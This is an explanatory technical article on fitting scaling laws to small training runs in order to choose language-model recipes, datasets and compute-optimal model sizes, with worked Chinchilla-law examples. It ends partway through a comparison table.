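# Using scaling laws to choose among models before full training

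## What is being chosen, and what a scaling law is

Training a large language model at full scale costs so much that a developer can usually pay for it only once, and there are nearly always several candidate models to choose from. The candidates may differ in their training data, network design or training settings. Developers usually compare them by training small versions of each and forecasting how the large versions would perform. A scaling law is the formula used to make this forecast. It is fitted to the results of small runs and gives the expected result of a larger one. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) count scaling laws among the most important tools developers have for judging a change without full-scale training.

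The small runs cost money too. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated that final runs made up 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending. The remainder includes synthetic data and basic research, so it overstates what these companies spend on comparing candidates. Still, they spend more on exploration as a whole than on final runs, so a method for choosing among models has to be cheap as well as accurate.

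Three decisions are of this kind. The most familiar is which recipe to train at full scale, where a recipe is everything that defines a training run apart from its scale, including the architecture, data and optimizer. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) studied this decision by training models of 14 sizes on 25 text datasets, to see how well results from the small models predict which dataset is best for the largest.

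A team may instead have to decide which of several runs already under way to continue, based on the early part of each. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses the start of a run to forecast the rest. The network ranked pairs of runs with different settings correctly 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for a conventional fitted curve.

In the last case, the team has to choose among models that someone else has already trained and released. It wants to fine-tune one of them, which means training it further on data from the team's own task. The team does short fine-tuning runs on part of that data and uses them to predict the result of fine-tuning on all of it.

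### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Scaling laws forecast the average of this loss over text that the model did not see in training, measured in nats per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 nats. At a loss of 2.8 nats, the typical probability is about 6%.

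Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and N stands for how many there are. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs, for floating-point operations) that the training takes, and a simple rule links the three:

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through the network takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the preceding text the model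 uses. For the largest models in DataDecide, with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^20 FLOPs.

Training proceeds in many small steps, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. The settings they fix before training are called hyperparameters. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Developers rarely hold it constant, and their plan for changing it is called the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, raised the rate steadily over the first 3,000 steps and then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. Because of the schedule, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run generally differs from the final model of a run half as long, even though both have seen the same number of tokens.

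### The power law with a constant

The simplest scaling law that developers use in practice has one variable, compute:

L(C) = E + aC^(-b)

L is the loss. The second term, the reducible loss, shrinks as compute grows. The coefficient a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how fast it falls. E, the irreducible loss, stays the same however large the run is. OpenAI used this form to forecast the final loss of GPT-4 from much smaller runs, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Other laws treat N and D as separate variables, which a developer needs in order to decide how to divide a budget between them.

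To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose C is compute in units of 10^20 FLOPs, E = 1.80, a = 1.00 and b = 0.15.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.000 | 2.800 | |
| 10^21 | 0.708 | 2.508 | 0.292 |
| 10^22 | 0.501 | 2.301 | 0.207 |
| 10^23 | 0.355 | 2.155 | 0.146 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(-0.15), or 0.708. This removes 29% of the remaining reducible loss, so the gain in nats gets smaller each time.

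Subtracting E from both sides and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log a − b log C

which is a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic. Without the subtraction the line bends, because E makes up a growing share of the total and the curve flattens as it approaches it. The difference matters for forecasts. Someone who drew a straight line through the logarithms of the first two total losses in the table, 2.800 and 2.508, and extended it to 10^23 FLOPs would expect a loss of 2.01. The true value on this curve is 2.155, so the forecast is nearly 7% too optimistic.

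The loss has a floor because text is not fully predictable. A sentence can continue in many ways, and even a perfect model could only give each continuation its true probability. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore read E as an estimate of the data's entropy, a measure of its inherent unpredictability, and the reducible loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reaches the same limit for text by a theoretical argument. In practice, E has to be estimated from the fit, and small runs provide little information about it because their losses are far above the floor. Henighan and colleagues obtained values for images, video and mathematics problems, but concluded that even the largest language models of the time gave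 no meaningful estimate for language. Kaplan and colleagues had left the constant out. With their exponent of 0.050, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the whole loss by 11%, a trend they acknowledged must eventually stop.

The power law is an empirical pattern. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) called it premature to conclude that large networks follow one, since other curve shapes can fit the data about as well.

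This way of choosing models is older than large language models. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) wanted to decide whether a new network for reading handwritten digits was worth three weeks of training on a full set of 60,000 examples. They fitted a power law with a constant to three measurements on smaller sets and forecast less than half the error of the existing network, LeNet. The full training agreed well with the forecast. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) identifies this as the earliest known fit of such a curve to observed data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found power laws in the amount of training data across translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across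 Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) combined model size and data size in one formula with a constant, and forecast results with an average error under 5% from models with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. Kaplan and colleagues then showed that the loss of language models falls smoothly with parameters, tokens and compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Relying on small experiments has proved harder than these results suggested. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recall that the two most influential studies, by Kaplan's group and by the team behind the model Chinchilla, contradicted each other on how to divide compute between parameters and tokens.

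### Accurate forecasts and correct choices

A set of small runs of one recipe at several scales is a ladder, and the full-scale run that the developer wants to forecast is the target run. Dividing the compute of the target run by that of the largest run in the fit gives the extrapolation factor, a rough measure of how far the forecast reaches. The usual measure of its accuracy is the absolute relative error:

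|forecast loss − actual loss| / actual loss

Marin's *About Delphi*, which describes an open suite of language models, gives an example of both. The team used smaller runs to preregister a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast extrapolated by a factor of 300, and its error was within 0.2%.

That is unusually good, since the best error Choshen and colleagues typically obtained across the many published model families they collected was about 4%. They take this to be roughly the smallest difference that experimenters can measure reliably, because training the same recipe from different random starts can give results that differ by up to 3.5%. In the invented example above, lowering the loss by 4% from its value at 10^22 FLOPs takes nearly four times the compute, so a candidate with that advantage would be well worth finding.

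When choosing between models, it is a mistake to look only at the size of the forecast error. For example, two methods might forecast the full-scale losses of two hypothetical candidates, A and B.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 2.30 | 2.28 | B |
| Method 1 | 2.28 (error 0.9%) | 2.29 (error 0.4%) | A |
| Method 2 | 2.53 (error 10%) | 2.51 (error 10%) | B |

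Method 1 is accurate to within 1% on both candidates, but a developer who trusted it would train the worse one. Method 2 leads to the right choice even though its forecasts for both are badly wrong. The forecast gap between A and B equals the true gap plus the difference between the two errors, so an error common to both candidates cancels. A method picks the wrong candidate when its errors differ by more than the true gap, in the direction that favors the worse candidate. When the candidates are as close as these, a small difference in errors is enough.

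Some developers therefore forecast the gap directly. In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for recommendation models at Meta, comparing each proposed change with a baseline trained at the same reduced scale. When they used the small-scale gap itself as the forecast for 14 changes held back for testing, its rank correlation with the full-scale results was 0.755 (1 would be a perfect ordering). The ordering was perfect among the six changes whose effect exceeded the difference between repeated identical runs. Six changes is a small sample, and these are not language models, but the result fits the arithmetic, since a forecast error of a given size is less likely to reverse a large gap than a small one.

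How much errors cancel depends on whether the candidates' curves have the same shape. Hestness and colleagues found that changing the architecture for a given task shifted the curve up or down but did not change the exponent. If this were always true, and the constant could be ignored, the ratio between two candidates' losses would be the same at every scale, and one small run of each would be enough to rank them. Cortes and colleagues had already sketched the opposite case, in which the best of three classifiers at 10,000 training examples is no longer the best beyond 15,000. Choshen and colleagues later found that the fitted parameters often differ dramatically between families of language models. This does not directly contradict Hestness and colleagues, because those families also differ in their training data, but it shows that assuming a common shape is unsafe.

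Magnusson and colleagues score a method by its decision accuracy, the share of candidate pairs for which it picks the one that does better at full scale. Random guessing would score 50%. They ranked 25 text datasets by the benchmark scores of models with 150 million parameters. This ranking had a decision accuracy of about 80% at 1 billion parameters and used roughly 2% of the compute of the larger runs. They point out that earlier work had mostly shown either that one chosen model turned out well or that forecasts for a few models had low error. Neither kind of evidence shows whether a rejected candidate would have done better.

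Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, criticizes decision accuracy for counting every misordered pair equally, however far apart the two candidates are in performance. With 25 candidates there are 300 pairs. A method that put the worst candidate first and ordered the other 24 perfectly would get only 24 pairs wrong, for a decision accuracy of 92%, but the developer would spend the whole budget on the worst candidate. Viola captures this with regret, the difference between the chosen candidate's result and the best candidate's. Regret can also rate a method more favorably than decision accuracy does. When the leading candidates are nearly tied, a method may misorder many of them and still choose one that performs almost as well as the best.

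## Finding the best model size and token count for a compute budget

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. The split between model size and token count that gives the lowest loss lies between these extremes, and it differs from one recipe to another. A developer therefore needs a rough idea of each candidate's best split before comparing candidates. If the developer trains them all at one convenient size and token count, a candidate whose best split happens to be there has an advantage.

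The best model size for a given compute budget can differ greatly between training recipes. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) compares ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, with diffusion models, which produce text by gradually removing noise. At equal compute, the best model size for one diffusion recipe was 3.4 times smaller than for the ordinary recipe. Testing the diffusion recipe at the ordinary recipe's best size would have given it far too many parameters and too little text. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) found the opposite shift, toward larger models and less text, for networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses. The compute-optimal run at 10^20 FLOPs had 2.44 billion parameters and 7.1 billion tokens, or about 3 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual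 rule of thumb of 20.

The best number of tokens per parameter can also differ between recipes with the same architecture. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) note in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, also matters. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best number of bytes of text per parameter stayed roughly constant, so a recipe with longer tokens needs fewer of them.

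### The Chinchilla law and its optimum

Most work on this problem starts from a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted at DeepMind. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their conclusions:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are positive constants that depend on the recipe. The formula assumes training uses each token about once.

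With a fixed budget, adding parameters shrinks the second term but leaves compute for fewer tokens, so the third term grows. To find the best balance, use C = 6ND to replace D with C/(6N):

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6/C)^β·N^β

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

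In words, a 1% increase in N would lower the loss by as much as the matching 1% cut in D would raise it. Solving for N, and then for D, gives

N* = G·(C/6)^p

D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(1−p)

where p = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponent p determines how the best split changes with the budget. If α and β are equal, p is 0.5. The best N and D then grow at the same rate, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. If p is above 0.5, the best number of tokens per parameter falls as the budget grows.

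Substituting N* and D* into the law gives a lowest reachable loss of E plus a constant times C^(−αβ/(α+β)). This is the one-variable power law in compute from the previous section, so that law describes a ladder whose runs are all compute-optimal. If some runs are far from their optimum and others are close to it, their losses do not lie on one such curve.

### A worked example at 10^21 FLOPs

Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to Hoffmann's data, for reasons explained below. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For a budget of 10^21 FLOPs:

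- p = 0.3658/0.7136 = 0.5126
- G = (167.64/762.85)^(1/0.7136) = 0.1196
- C/6 = 1.667 × 10^20
- N* = 0.1196 × (1.667 × 10^20)^0.5126 ≈ 2.78 billion parameters
- D* = 1.667 × 10^20 / (2.78 × 10^9) ≈ 60 billion tokens
- L = 1.8172 + 0.2503 + 0.2380 ≈ 2.31 nats

This is about 22 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio of around 20 that Besiroglu and colleagues derive from their fit. The next table shows what the same law predicts if the developer spends the same budget on a model that is larger or smaller than the best size. The last column shows the share of compute that the best split could save while reaching the same loss.

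| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Excess loss | Wasted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 billion | 240 billion | 345 | 2.366 | 0.060 | 48% |
| 1.39 billion | 120 billion | 86 | 2.320 | 0.015 | 16% |
| 2.78 billion | 60 billion | 22 | 2.306 | 0 | 0% |
| 5.56 billion | 30 billion | 5.4 | 2.321 | 0.015 | 16% |
| 11.1 billion | 15 billion | 1.3 | 2.367 | 0.061 | 49% |

Loss changes little near the best model size. For the same compute budget, doubling or halving the model raises the loss by only 0.015 nats, or 0.65%, so a developer does not need to know the best size precisely. A twofold error in size looks more serious when measured in compute, because at this scale even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of compute.

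If two candidates miss their best sizes by the same factor in the same direction, their excess losses largely cancel, as shared forecast errors do. The comparison can mislead when only one candidate is near its best size. On this curve, a model 3.4 times too large, as in the diffusion example, has a loss about 0.05 nats higher than it would at the best size, which is more than twice the 0.02-nat gap between the hypothetical candidates A and B in the previous section.

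### Three ways to estimate the optimum

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways.

One method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" uses whole training curves. The paper trained models of each size four times, with the longest schedule 16 times the shortest, and plotted each run's loss against the compute used so far. For each of 1,500 compute values, it then found the run with the lowest loss. Fitting a power law to the model sizes of these runs gave an exponent of p = 0.50 for how the best model size grows with compute.

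A second method, the isoFLOP method, fixes the compute and varies the model size. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. At each budget, it trained models of many sizes and set the token counts so that every run used the same compute. When the final losses at one budget are plotted against the logarithm of the model size N, they form a U-shaped curve. The paper fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. It then fitted a power law to the nine best sizes and found that the best N grows with compute C as C^p, with p = 0.49.

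The parametric fit estimated all five constants of the law at once from the final losses of all the runs. Putting these constants into the formula for N* gave p = 0.46.

To test the conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation, but it also used a better optimizer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size and token count. In a smaller test that kept more things equal, they trained two models at 10^21 FLOPs, the budget of the worked example. One had 2.80 billion parameters, close to their own estimate of the optimum, and the other had 4.74 billion, close to the estimate from Kaplan and colleagues' earlier law. The smaller model reached the lower loss.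 The refitted law predicts a difference of only about 0.009 nats, another sign that loss changes little with model size near the optimum.

The isoFLOP method has become the most popular of the three because it needs only simple fits, but it has biases. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu et al., 2026) shows that it can give a wrong answer even on noiseless data. Unless α equals β, the valley is lopsided, and the lowest point of a fitted parabola is not quite the lowest point of the valley. With Hoffmann's published exponents, the effect is small. In the paper's simulations, the forecast of the best token count at 10^24 FLOPs was too low by 0.3% when the model sizes ran from half to twice the optimum, and by 5.1% when they ran from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. When one exponent was three times the other, the error reached 23%.

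The developer does not know the best size in advance, so they can also easily center the tested sizes too high or too low. If the centers are off by the same factor at every budget, the estimate of p is still correct, but every estimate of the best size is off by a constant factor. If that factor changes as the budget grows, the estimate of p is wrong too, and the error in the predicted best size increases with the extrapolation factor.

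Czech and colleagues estimated the practical cost using the published isoFLOP data for Meta's Llama 3. When extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabolas gave a best token count about 60% higher than a parametric fit to the same data. They estimated the waste at 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. The two methods nearly agreed once they removed the isoFLOP curves that were badly centered or almost flat. A developer can make the same check by plotting each curve and discarding any whose lowest point is near the edge.

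### What was wrong with the original parametric fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' parametric fit gave a model-size exponent of 0.46, close to the roughly 0.50 from their other two methods, but at Chinchilla's scale it implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20. To find out why, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the position and color of the dots in one of the paper's figures and repeated the fit.

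"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" found two problems with the fit published by Hoffmann's team. First, the team rounded the constants too much, reporting β as 0.28 when the paper's source file had 0.2849. For a run on 100 billion tokens, this rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13%. Second, the team averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the optimizer stop before it reached the best fit. Hoffmann's team later confirmed this.

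Stopping early also made the result look far too certain. The paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for p, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their fit gave 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, consistent with the other two methods. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the extraction more precisely and found p close to 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide as the original.

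The finding that N and D should grow equally still holds, but the uncertainty is larger than many readers of the 2022 paper assumed. For runs of 10^26 FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The constants are even less certain. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla data. In each set, it found curves that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fit did, but differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for a given loss far beyond the data.

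The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) used a formula in which model size and token count interact. At frontier budgets, its best ratios of tokens to parameters differed from the Chinchilla law's by more than a factor of ten. However, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) found that the best model size grew as the square root of compute in two large collections of runs, one of which *Skaling* had also used.

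### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Under Hoffmann's law, both should grow about 3.2 times. Kaplan's exponent p was 0.73, and Hoffmann's was about 0.50. Developers followed the earlier advice for GPT-3 and several later models, which were therefore too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

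Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained the discrepancy. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate had hardly fallen. This makes short runs look worse than they would with a schedule matched to their length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's setup with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and corrected one thing at a time. The table shows their results on one of two datasets; results on the other were similar.

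| Setup (each row keeps the earlier corrections, except as noted) | Exponent p | Best tokens per parameter, range over budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune optimizer settings for each size (no decay) | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

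The last layer of a language model turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. Kaplan's team left this layer out when counting compute. It accounts for about 10% of the total in the largest of Porian's models but about 90% in the smallest, so leaving it out distorts the comparison between sizes.

Kaplan's team raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps for models of every size. For small models, this warmup was about as long as the best training run for the budget, or longer. The extra tokens needed to complete it left less of a small budget for parameters. Once budgets were large enough to get past the warmup, the best token count grew slowly and the best model size grew quickly, so the estimated exponent for model size was too high. The fixed batch size (the amount of text processed in each step) caused a similar problem because small models trained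 for only a few hundred steps.

Learning-rate decay, the first suspected cause, changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the exponent in the last row reaches Hoffmann's value without any decay. But Porian and colleagues found that decay substantially lowers the loss at both small and large scales, so a developer still has to handle decay the same way for all candidates.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes more of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team counted parameters, which excluded the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers the network can process. This table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but a model in the Chinchilla family with about 10 million other parameters has roughly another 10 million in its embeddings. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla law, restricted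 them to the model sizes Kaplan's team had used, and left out the embeddings. The fitted exponent was 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

These two accounts are easier to combine than they look because they start from different versions of Kaplan's exponent. The raw exponent was 0.88, and a correction for batch size lowered it to the published 0.73. Pearce and Song explain the corrected figure, while Porian's team started from the raw one and so had more to explain. Both trace the disagreement to choices that hardly affect large models but distort results for small models, which developers use to choose between candidates.

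Errors in parameter counts can leave the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost unchanged. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differ by up to 15.2% from what its model descriptions imply. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. They then tested deliberate errors. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with compute. This second kind of error changes the counts of small models by a much larger percentage than those of large ones, as leaving out the embeddings does.

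Lourie and colleagues found that, after very thorough hyperparameter tuning, six ways of counting parameters all produced a reasonable scaling law. Their models had 4 million to 34 million parameters, sizes at which errors from the counting method should be largest. Still, a developer should count parameters and compute the same way for every candidate, and Pearce and Song recommend using total parameters and total compute.

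### Models trained past the compute-optimal point

The compute-optimal point minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterward. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so a smaller model saves compute with every use. If the model is used enough, these savings justify training a smaller model on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla law, which is called over-training. Czech and colleagues observe that developers usually aim to over-train small and medium-sized production models, but still often train the largest models in a family near the compute-optimal point.

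Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, rewrote the problem accordingly. They fixed the loss that the model has to reach and minimized the total compute over its lifetime:

6·N·D(training) + 2·N·D(use)

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" gives the example of a developer who plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same loss takes more training compute but reduces the total for training and use by 17%. If the developer instead wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text as the larger model would need, which reduces total compute by 28%. These figures are approximate because they use Hoffmann's original constants, and calculating them requires a forecast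 of demand before training starts.

For a developer choosing between recipes, the difficulty is that the best recipe at 20 tokens per parameter may not be the best at several hundred. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, rewrote the Chinchilla law in a form that makes this visible. With M for the tokens per parameter, and assuming that α and β are equal, it becomes

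L = E + (u·M^g + v·M^(−g))·C^(−g)

where g is α/2, and u and v are A and B multiplied by the same constant. The exponent on C does not depend on M. Over-training therefore shifts a recipe's curve upward without changing how fast it falls, and the size of the shift depends on u and v.

Suppose two recipes, P and Q, share the same E and g = 0.175. P has u = 1.00 and v = 2.85, while Q has u = 0.90 and v = 3.20. At 20 tokens per parameter, P's reducible loss is about 1% lower than Q's, but at 640 tokens per parameter, Q's is about 5% lower than P's. Over-training favors Q because Q makes better use of its parameters, while P's advantage is in its use of data. A developer who intends to over-train should therefore compare the candidates at the target run's ratio, or fit a law that covers that ratio.

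Gadre and colleagues accurately forecast the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens (640 per parameter) by fitting their law to five small models, four trained at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. The large model took 300 times as much compute to train as the five small ones combined.

Including at least one over-trained model in the fit seems important. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss was still falling at the highest ratios. When they fitted the Chinchilla law only to runs with 100 tokens per parameter or fewer, it overestimated the benefit of more text. The fitted constants were also unstable: E rose from 0.17 to 1.45 when they included all the runs. Videau and colleagues found that the law's errors reach several percent where N and D are most out of balance, enough to hide the differences between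 many candidates.

### When the data runs out

The Chinchilla law also assumes an unlimited supply of new text. At 10^24 FLOPs, the refitted constants give an optimum of about 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. A developer whose best dataset holds 200 billion tokens would have to train on it almost nine times, and repeated text improves a model less than new text does.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much less. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text, and replaced D in the law with

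D + w·D′

where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and w is the value of one such token relative to a fresh one. They found that w falls as the repetition continues, and that it is lower for larger models and for datasets that are already large relative to the model. According to their fitted constants, a 600-million-parameter model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter gains about as much from three extra passes as from 2.1 new datasets of the same size. However often it repeats the data, the gain never exceeds about four.

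A common rule is that four passes over the data are nearly as good as fresh text. Extrapolating their scaling law, Qin and colleagues conclude that this holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters near the compute-optimal ratio, and that larger models should use fewer passes. They also expect paraphrasing to stop helping at 7 billion parameters or more. Both conclusions are better treated as warnings than as settings to copy, because they concern models much larger than any the team trained, and the law's loss predictions for repeated-data runs are typically off by about 3.5%.

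The problem is most serious when the candidates are datasets. A small, carefully filtered dataset can beat a larger, less filtered one in every short run, because none of those runs is long enough to exhaust it. The target run may need many passes over the small dataset but only one over the larger one. Before trusting a ranking of datasets, a developer should compare the number of unique tokens in each with the number of tokens the target run will use. If a dataset has too few, each small run should use a sample of it, sized so that the run repeats the sample as many times as the target run would repeat the full dataset.

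## Designing the small training runs

Once the developer has a rough idea of each candidate's best split, they can design its ladder of small training runs. They need to decide how many runs to train, how large to make them, how widely to vary the tokens per parameter and how thoroughly to tune each size. All four use compute, and most of the evidence on how to divide it among them is about forecast error. Much less of the evidence tests whether the forecasts pick the right candidate.

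### How many models, and how large

The broadest evidence comes from Choshen and colleagues, who collected the losses of 485 models that other groups had trained and published. The models came from more than 40 families and had 1.9 million recorded training steps. Models in a family, such as Pythia, OPT or GPT-3, share an architecture and training data and differ only in size and token count. For each family, the team set aside the largest model, fitted the Chinchilla law to smaller ones and compared the forecast with the loss the largest model reached late in training. They repeated this with different subsets of the smaller models, fitting more than 1,000 laws. The baseline, which assumed that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one, had an average error of 18%.

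Models closer in size to the target generally gave better forecasts, but the effect was weak and uneven. For GPT-3, Gopher and OPT, the four smallest models were enough to bring the error below 10%. Pythia's smallest models were not predictive, but its other models gave reliable forecasts for a model 34 times larger. Adding a bigger model sometimes made the forecast worse, because a single run with an unusual loss, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, can distort the whole fitted curve. Cross-validation within the model family did not detect such runs.

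Choshen and colleagues suggest training more models, with five as a safe minimum. They advise training models of different sizes rather than repeating one size, because the extra sizes average out seed variation and also add information about scale. They leave open how to space the sizes.

A developer who can train only one small model can take some of the scaling law's constants from earlier work. Choshen and colleagues took A and α, which describe how loss falls as parameters are added, from an earlier study and fitted the remaining constants to checkpoints of a single model size. Using 1-billion-parameter checkpoints from the OLMo family, they predicted the 7-billion-parameter model's loss to within 1%. For the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, the error was 15% when they used 30-billion-parameter checkpoints and 37% when they used 8.7-billion-parameter ones. Reusing constants is also risky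 for comparing training recipes, because it assumes that every recipe gains equally from extra parameters, and the recipes may differ in how much they gain.

Each run can supply many data points if its intermediate checkpoints are used. Choshen and colleagues found that laws fitted to these checkpoints were much more accurate than laws fitted only to the end of training, provided they dropped the earliest part. For OPT and Pythia, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. That threshold suits large models, but a 134-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter is trained on only 2.7 billion tokens, so for small models the cutoff has to be a fraction of the run.

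These fits ignore the effect of the learning-rate schedule on mid-run checkpoints. Lourie and colleagues avoid this problem with a moderate amount of extra compute. They train each model at a constant learning rate after warmup and save a checkpoint after every eighth of the run. From each checkpoint they branch off a short extra run, 25% as long as the training so far, in which the learning rate falls almost to zero. This produces eight finished models, each trained on a different number of tokens, for 2.125 times the compute of the main run. Training the eight models separately would take 5.625 times, so branching saves 62% of the compute. They too discard the shortest runs, dropping the first two of the eight because these fit the law poorly.

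### The spread of tokens per parameter

Many ladders fix tokens per parameter, often near 20, because that is sensible for training a model, but it makes the separate effects of N and D on the loss hard to measure. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law studies, found that the fitted law shifts substantially when the range of ratios in the data changes. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason.

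Suppose every run has k tokens per parameter, so that D = kN. The Chinchilla law becomes

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

If α and β are equal, the last two terms merge:

L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α)

A and B affect the loss only through the sum in brackets. Raising A and lowering B to keep that sum fixed leaves the forecast for every run on the ladder unchanged, so no number of runs at that ratio can determine A and B separately. The next table shows two invented laws with α = β = 0.35 that predict exactly the same loss at 20 tokens per parameter.

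| | Law X | Law Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 600 |
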